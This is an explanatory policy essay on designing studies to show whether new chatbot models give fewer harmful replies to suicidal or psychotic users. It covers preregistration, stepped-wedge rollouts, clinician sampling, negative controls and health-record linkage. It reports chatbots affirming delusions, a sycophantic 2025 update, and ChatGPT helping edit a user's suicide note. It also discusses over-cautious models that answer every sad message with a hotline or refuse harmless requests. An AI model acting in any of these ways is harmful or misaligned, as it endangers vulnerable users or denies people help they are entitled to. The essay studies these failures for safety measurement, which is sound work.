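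Adam's Law could strengthen this incentive. The maximum penalty per affected child is $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If an internal study shows that a safeguard often fails and the company does nothing, a prosecutor could use the study to argue for the higher penalty. Some duties also depend on what the company finds. When it determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line. A company with a weak classifier will make fewer such determinations and so have to act less often.

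Not testing is also legally risky, because a jury may consider it negligent. OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress in October 2025 despite the prospect of liability, two months after Raine's parents sued. It hasn't updated them since. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason, but the cost of the work or an unwelcome result could explain the lack of updates just as well.

The simplest remedy is to require every large developer to measure the same thing, so that those who look for problems aren't the only ones with damaging numbers. Lawmakers could also limit how plaintiffs use the required figures. US drug rules do something similar by letting a manufacturer report a suspected reaction without admitting that its drug was the cause. Such protection should cover the act of measuring, but it shouldn't shield companies that knew about a danger and ignored it.

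### Access to the conversations of people who died

Some families never sue. The journalist Laura Reiley and her husband chose not to after their daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. Rottenberg had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry, while her real therapist did not know she was suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the conversations run to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* (Giacomazzo) reports that ChatGPT also helped edit her suicide note.

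In an October 2026 essay in Vanity Fair, Reiley called on OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. Altman had refused to release them without the users' consent. Giacomazzo reports that Altman had also said experts "aren't sure what to do" about suicide and chatbots, and that Reiley replied that researchers have been asking for exactly this data. An OpenAI spokesperson expressed sympathy and said the company continues to strengthen its safeguards with clinicians' help.

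Reiley has a good argument, because other samples contain very few of these conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which is 1.8 million people at ChatGPT's current size. If users die by suicide at the world's average rate, about 2,100 do so each week. Even if all 2,100 had shown such signs that week, they would be only about one in 870 of those who did. A clinician could read hundreds of at-risk conversations without finding one that preceded a death.

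A systematic review would start from a region's death records instead of from the families who come forward. Researchers would find out who had used a chatbot, then read their last months of conversations. They could learn how many had confided only in the chatbot, which warning signs it missed and whether its replies discouraged them from seeking help. Knowing the total number of deaths, they could also calculate the share that followed bad replies, and repeat the review later to see whether it had fallen. If that share were 3%, they would need about 1,500 deaths from each period to detect a halving, by the formula applied earlier to Anthropic's conversations.

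Such a review alone couldn't show that the replies contributed to the deaths. The chatbot may have given equally bad replies to thousands of people who survived, so researchers would need to read similar conversations from living users too.

Altman's objection about consent deserves more weight than Reiley gives it when she calls the privacy argument "a little rich". Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents, and nobody can ask her whether she would have wanted strangers to read about them. Conversations like hers also describe friends and relatives who are still alive. If users expect researchers to read their messages after they die, some may stop telling anyone, even a chatbot, that they are suicidal.

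These concerns justify strict conditions more than refusal. US health privacy rules already let researchers study dead patients' records without the family's permission, under certain safeguards. An ethics board could approve each chatbot study, and researchers could read the conversations in a secure environment. OpenAI could also ask users in advance whether researchers may study their conversations after they die, much as governments ask people about organ donation. Those who agreed might differ from those who didn't, but researchers could compare the two groups' ages and patterns of use. Relying on relatives' consent would be quicker, but relatives may want to publish things the dead person wanted kept private, or withhold things that reflect badly on the family.

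Any review also requires that the conversations still exist. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies to keep relevant records for at least three years if they have alerted a parent to an imminent threat, or know of a child's death or serious self-harm linked to the conversations. The law gives researchers no right to see those records and doesn't cover adults. Rottenberg's parents have her conversations only because her best friend asked to look at her laptop months after she died.

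## A study design that could show a decline

A large developer could show within about two months that a new model gives fewer bad replies to at-risk users. Showing that fewer users become psychotic would take at least a year, many more accounts, and health records that the developer doesn't have. The following design combines methods from clinical trials, epidemiology and content moderation. No developer appears to have run such a study on conversational harms, so many of the numbers below are assumptions.

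### Registering the claim

Before releasing the new model, the developer files a dated plan in a public registry that it can't edit afterwards. The plan contains the written standard for a bad reply, the classifier's version and cutoff, the number of accounts, the length of the study and one main measure. It also defines success, for example as a fall of at least a third in the number of users who receive a reply that affirms a delusion or assists self-harm.

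Committing to one measure matters because a developer can track dozens. With 20 independent measures and no real change, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant improvement is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). The developer can still report the other 19 as secondary results.

The plan should also rule out changes to either model during the study. Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015), in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, interviewed researchers who had introduced health programmes in phases. One team, working with British GP surgeries, could see from incoming data whether its programme was succeeding, so it wrote a protocol in advance to avoid being tempted to adjust the programme midway. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault during the study should still fix it, in both groups on the same day, and report the fix.

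### Keeping conversations from before the change

A randomised comparison shows how much better the new model is than the old one, but the developer also needs conversations from before the release to show whether harm has fallen over time. In an invented example, the developer could save one week's conversations from a million randomly chosen accounts and delete them when the study ends. Some accounts would keep the old model for a while after the release.

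| Model | Period | At-risk users per million | Failure rate | Users with a bad reply, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Before the release | 1,500 | 9% | 135 |
| Old | After the release | 1,250 | 8% | 100 |
| New | After the release | 1,250 | 4% | 50 |

The new model halved the number, from 100 among users who still had the old model to 50 among those who had the new one. A simple before-and-after comparison shows a larger fall of 63%, from 135 to 50, because it includes the drop from 135 to 100 that happened without the new model. That drop may have happened because distressed users left or because the developer gave everyone a new safeguard.

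The same version of the classifier has to score the conversations from both periods. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles a similar problem in its daily estimates of how many views go to content that breaks its rules. The company records which policy, instructions and model produced each label, keeps using the same model version where it can, and periodically relabels old samples. The researchers found that daily swings in the estimates often came less from sampling error than from inconsistent labelling and shifts in topic, which a larger sample doesn't fix.

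### Choosing what the clinicians read

The study could compare two groups of 10 million accounts. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal intent, each group would have 15,000 at-risk users a week. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 23,500 accounts in each group, 13,500 of them at risk. Clinicians would rate a random sample of the flagged conversations without knowing which model was used or when the conversations took place.

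They also need to read some conversations that the classifier didn't flag, because those include the conversations of the other 1,500 at-risk users. A classifier can miss most cases and still look accurate. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a keyword filter for toxic comments that classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

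At-risk users whom the classifier misses can change the result. Suppose the new model halves the failure rate for flagged users, from 9% to 4.5%, but users whose distress is too subtle for the classifier get bad replies 30% of the time from both models. The number of at-risk users who get a bad reply falls by 36%, from 1,665 to about 1,060, while a study limited to flagged conversations would show a 50% decline.

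Only about one in 6,650 unflagged accounts belongs to an at-risk user, so reading them purely at random would waste most of the clinicians' time. Stratified sampling, which Meta uses for its prevalence figures, is more efficient. The strata here are bands of classifier scores. If stratum *h* contains *N*ₕ accounts and clinicians find *x*ₕ cases among the *n*ₕ they read, the estimated total is the sum over all strata of:

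*N*ₕ × *x*ₕ / *n*ₕ

Suppose 50,000 accounts scored just below the cutoff, and 1,200 of them belong to at-risk users. Clinicians who read 1,000 of these accounts would find about 24 at-risk users. Since they read one in 50 accounts, multiplying 24 by 50 gives the correct total of 1,200, with a 95% confidence interval from about 770 to 1,790.

In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They recommend first labelling a few items in every stratum to learn where more labels will help. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people judge every sampled item. At Pinterest, sampling by risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Dobi and colleagues stress that even the lowest-scoring items must have some chance of being selected.

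Those lowest-scoring accounts remain the weak point. If clinicians read 3,000 of the remaining 9.9 million accounts and found no cases, the upper limit under the rule of three would still be about 9,900 at-risk users. The classifier's recall could then be as low as 55%. To lower that limit to 1,500 users, the clinicians would have to read about 20,000 accounts and still find no cases. A second, more expensive model could screen a larger sample, but it would miss any cases it can't recognise.

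### Releasing the new model in random order

*The stepped wedge trial design* defines a stepped-wedge trial as one in which people or groups receive an intervention one after another, in random order, until everyone has it. A developer could randomly choose 10 million accounts to receive the new model in the first week and another 10 million to receive it last, four weeks later. Everyone else could switch in between, on any schedule. Apart from the model, the first and last groups would differ only by chance, and a holiday or a news story about chatbot delusions would affect both.

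OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tries out candidate models on a small number of users before release, so it already has much of what this design requires. It would also need to measure bad replies, in addition to ratings, preferences and usage, and to release the model more slowly than its April 2025 update, which reached everyone in about a day.

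Random timing also simplifies the analysis. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) proves that a broad class of estimates is unbiased if the timing is random and nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation, and identifies the most precise one. Analysts can also run a permutation test, in which they shuffle the release dates among the accounts thousands of times, recalculate the difference each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the real difference.

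The registered plan should include rules for two complications. First, a user may continue an old conversation after the switch, so the new model builds on text the old one wrote. The analysts should report these conversations separately from new ones. Second, users may influence one another, for instance by sharing prompts. *Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials* recommends assigning whole groups rather than individuals when people in different arms are in frequent contact. Members of a family or company account, for example, should all switch on the same day.

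### Publishing whatever the result

The registered plan should set a publication date and give outside researchers the right to publish the results if the developer doesn't. Otherwise the developer could study every update and release only the flattering results. Among 40 updates that changed nothing, on average one would show a statistically significant improvement by chance.

The results should include the number of accounts in each group, the number flagged, the number read and the number with a bad reply, so that outsiders can recalculate the percentages. A disappointing result can still be informative. If the estimated reduction is 5%, with a confidence interval from −5% to 15%, the study has ruled out the possibility that the new model halved the problem.

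### How many accounts the study of replies needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 9% to 4.5% would take an *n* of about 480 at-risk users per group. The 9% is the October 2025 model's failure rate on OpenAI's deliberately hard test about suicide and self-harm, so the rate in real conversations may be much lower. If it were 0.9%, detecting a halving would take about 5,200 users per group. With 15,000 at-risk users per group each week, the study would have enough in the first week in either case.

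The clinicians' time is a tighter limit. Because the classifier's precision is 57%, they would have to read about 840 flagged accounts in each group to find 480 at-risk users. Five clinicians who each read 50 accounts a day could finish both groups in seven working days. At the lower failure rate, the same team would need about 72 working days.

The main measure should be the number of users who get a bad reply, counted among all assigned accounts. The failure rate alone could mislead, because a new model can change which conversations become at-risk. If it calms many users early, the conversations that still reach the classifier's cutoff will be the hardest ones, and the failure rate may rise even though fewer people get bad replies. In the example, the number of users with a bad reply would fall from 1,350 to 675 per group, a difference far too large to be chance.

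Facebook's 2012 experiment on voting had a related problem (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017, *Social influence and political mobilization*). The company randomly varied which users saw election-day messages, but some users also received a phone notification that caused them to log in. Comparing only people who logged in would have biased the results, so the researchers compared everyone they could match to a voting record, whether or not the person had logged in.

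### How many accounts a study of psychosis needs

In the earlier example based on the incidence that Jongsma and colleagues found, halving chatbot-caused psychosis lowered the total from 27.6 to 27.1 new cases per 100,000 people a year. To detect that drop, each group would need about 172 million accounts followed for a year, by the same formula. Two such groups would include 29% of ChatGPT's users, and few other products have enough users for the study.

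If experts can tell which cases involved the chatbot, most of the unrelated cases can be excluded from the comparison. The required sample size then depends heavily on how accurate their judgments are.

| What the study counts | Old model, cases per 100,000 | New model, cases per 100,000 | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new psychosis | 27.6 | 27.1 | 172 million |
| Chatbot-caused cases, identified perfectly | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.7 million |
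| 70% of chatbot-caused cases, plus 5% of the others by mistake | 2.03 | 1.68 | 24 million |
| 30% of chatbot-caused cases, plus 10% of the others by mistake | 2.96 | 2.81 | 201 million |

Even with the fairly good judgments in the third row, the measured fall is only 17%, although the true fall is 50%. With poor judgments, the study needs more accounts than if it had counted every case.

Cancer researchers also have to choose between counting deaths from one cancer and counting all deaths. Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues (2019), in *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials*, simulated lung cancer screening among heavy smokers. A trial with 2,000 people per group could detect a fall in lung cancer deaths after 16 years, but detecting a fall in all deaths required at least 40,000 per group.

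Counting only deaths from the cancer being screened for can introduce two biases, and both have counterparts for chatbots. One is sticky-diagnosis bias: screening finds more cancers, so doctors may attribute more of the deaths in the screened group to the cancer. Similarly, if a new chatbot urged users to tell a doctor about their conversations, more medical notes would mention the chatbot, and experts would link more cases of harm to it even if it caused fewer.

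The other is slippery-linkage bias, in which screening or the treatment that follows leads to a death that nobody connects to the screening. If a new model refuses to talk to a frightened user, who then stops using chatbots and becomes psychotic, the experts will probably classify the case as unrelated, which would make the new model look safer than it is.

*Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death* points out that blinding protects against bias in the experts' judgments, but blinding can't correct for notes that are more complete in one group than in the other. If the true rate of harm were the same in both groups but doctors recorded chatbot use in 80% of the relevant cases in one and 40% in the other, blinded experts would find half as many cases in the second. Interviewers should therefore ask every patient with psychosis the same questions.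 The study should also report the total number of psychosis cases in each group. That total would be too imprecise to confirm a small benefit, but it could reveal a large harm that the experts had classified as unrelated to chatbot use.

*Outcome measures in clinical trials of treatments for acute severe haemorrhage* notes that little empirical evidence shows that expert committees make trials much more accurate. Committees may help more with chatbot cases, where the cause is harder to establish than the cause of most deaths, but nobody has tested this. A pilot study should measure the experts' error rates before researchers choose a group size.

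Enrolling only high-risk users would help more. Suppose the classifier had flagged 1% of accounts before the release, and those accounts would have 60% of the chatbot-caused cases and 20% of the others. Their total rate of psychosis would be 592 per 100,000 with the old model and 562 with the new one. A study would need about one million flagged accounts per group to detect that difference, and experts would not have to decide what caused each case. The result would apply only to users whose risk was already visible, and linking these users to their medical records would be especially intrusive.

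Whichever users it enrols, the study should also record relapses and days in hospital, because a count of first episodes leaves out people who were already ill.

### Where the health data would come from

A company can link an experiment to outside records, as Facebook did in its election studies. In 2012 the researchers matched 15 million of the 254 million eligible users, or about 6%, to public voting records from 13 states by name, state and date of birth. At that rate, a psychosis study that needed 24 million matched people per group would need to start with about 400 million accounts per group.

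Medical records aren't public, and many chatbot users don't give their full name, so a developer could more realistically ask volunteers for permission to link their accounts to their records, and only then assign them at random to the old or new model. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the two groups of volunteers would still be comparable.

The size of the smaller group also limits how precise the estimate can be. Facebook withheld both messages from only 1% of users, so the researchers had 14.5 million matched people eligible for both messages but only 150,139 eligible for neither. Their simplest estimate of the effect on turnout had a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Splitting the same people evenly would have made that margin about one-fifth as large.

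### Checking the measurements with negative controls

A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) defines a negative-control outcome as one that the exposure can't cause but that is open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. If the control shows an effect, something is wrong with the study.

A good control for replies is each user's first message after the release, because the new model hasn't answered yet and can't have influenced it. The classifier should flag the same share of these messages in both groups. A difference would suggest that the assignment wasn't random or that the classifier worked differently on the two groups. The clinicians could also rate identical conversations labelled with different periods, to check whether the labels sway them.

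Appendicitis is one control for psychosis. If the group with the new model also had 10% fewer cases of appendicitis, its medical records would probably be less complete than the other group's. If appendicitis affects 100 people in 100,000 a year, chance alone would usually make two groups of 24 million differ by less than about 2%. Another control is psychosis that began before the release, because experts should attribute the same share of those cases to the chatbot in both groups.

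Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what counts as a null result. Otherwise a developer could dismiss a 4% difference in appendicitis as trivial after seeing it. Even a null result doesn't prove that the study is sound. According to *Negative controls*, two opposing biases can cancel out in the control comparison and still distort the main one.

### Is it fair to delay a safer model?

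Some users would keep a model the developer expects to be worse. Prost and colleagues reject the common defence that everyone gets the intervention eventually, because they see no ethical argument for withholding an effective treatment even temporarily. In their view, a phased trial needs genuine uncertainty about the size of the benefit, or about whether it outweighs any harm.

That uncertainty often exists with chatbots. OpenAI's April 2025 update looked good in the company's tests but turned out to be worse than the version it replaced. If a developer has strong evidence that the current model is dangerous, it should replace the model immediately and accept weaker evidence about the improvement. If it would release the new model in phases anyway, choosing the order at random adds no delay and gives better evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

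The study of replies can also be small. If the failure rate is 9%, a million accounts held back from the new model for one week would include 1,500 at-risk users, about three times the number needed. If the new model halves the rate, about 68 of those users would receive a bad reply that it would have prevented. With 10 million accounts, the number would be 675 a week, so a developer should use the larger group only if a pilot shows that bad replies are rarer than expected. An independent board should be able to stop the study early.

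The psychosis study is much harder to defend. Withholding the new model from 24 million accounts for a year would lead to about 120 additional cases of psychosis if the model works as hoped. A developer could not reasonably do this after the study of replies had shown a large improvement. Shortening the delay to four weeks doesn't solve the problem, because psychosis may develop later, when both groups have the new model. One of the teams that Prost and colleagues interviewed concluded that stepped-wedge trials suit interventions that work quickly. A year-long randomised study comparing two safeguards that experts consider equally promising would be more acceptable, but it would show only which safeguard was better, not how much harm had fallen since the old model.

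### Privacy, departures and over-cautious replies

Clinicians would have to read some very private conversations. The study of replies usually needs a few thousand conversations, and outside raters could read them in the kind of secure environment auditors would use. The developer should remove names, let users opt out, and delete the saved sample on a published date. A health study needs explicit consent, preferably given when the person is well.

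Users who switch to another chatbot are a more serious threat to the result. Suppose 3,000 of the 15,000 at-risk users in a group are especially hard to help, and 25% of them get a bad reply, compared with 5% of the other 12,000. The overall failure rate is 9%, or 1,350 users. If the new model irritates the 3,000 so much that they leave, the rate drops to 5% and the count to 600, even though no reply improved. The count falls because the developer can't see what the other chatbot tells the users who left.

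The developer should therefore report how many at-risk users leave each group and send the same survey to everyone it assigned, including people who left. The answers will be incomplete, but a large difference in departures would show that the replies alone can't establish whether harm has declined. One of the main advantages of a health study is that medical records would cover the people who left.

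A new model could drive users away by being too cautious, for instance by answering every sad message with a hotline number. The registered standard should count needless refusals as failures, and clinicians should rate replies to harmless conversations on similar subjects, such as a novelist's questions about a character's suicide. OpenAI tested the safety summaries it introduced in May 2026 and found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. That is reassuring about ordinary users, but an average over everyday chats is weak evidence about whether people in crisis keep using the model.

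### What small developers could afford

A chatbot with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 at-risk users a week at OpenAI's rate, or 75 in each of two equal groups. If these users were different people each week, each group would reach the 480 it needs in six or seven weeks. At a failure rate of 0.9%, the study would take well over a year, so a small developer may be able to detect only large improvements in fairly common failures. Several companies could share a classifier and a panel of clinicians, and pool their results if they used the same standard.

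Regulators could require less of small companies. Wei and colleagues explain that the EU's Digital Services Act applies its full requirements only to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. But size is a poor guide to risk per user, since companion apps such as Replika did much worse than ChatGPT in tests with simulated suicidal users. Regulators could reasonably exempt small developers from health studies but still expect them to have clinicians rate a random sample of replies.

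### What a company can do alone

| Part of the study | The developer's job | The outsider's job |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Write the plan | Date it and prevent later edits |
| Earlier conversations | Save a random sample | Check that the sample is random and complete |
| Classifier | Run one fixed version on both periods | Choose unflagged conversations to check |
| Ratings | Provide conversations without names, dates or model versions | Hire the clinicians and keep the list of which model wrote what |
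| Random release | Switch accounts on their assigned dates | Generate the assignments and check that the developer followed them |
| Health outcomes | Provide accounts and release dates, with users' consent | Link them to medical records and judge the cases |
| Publication | Release the counts | Publish them if the developer doesn't |

A developer could do everything except the health study with its own staff, and it would learn a great deal about its model's replies. But outsiders would have to trust that it had kept the raters blinded and hadn't dropped inconvenient accounts. The developer can't study psychosis alone, even for its own purposes, because it needs a health service or research institute to find out which users became ill.
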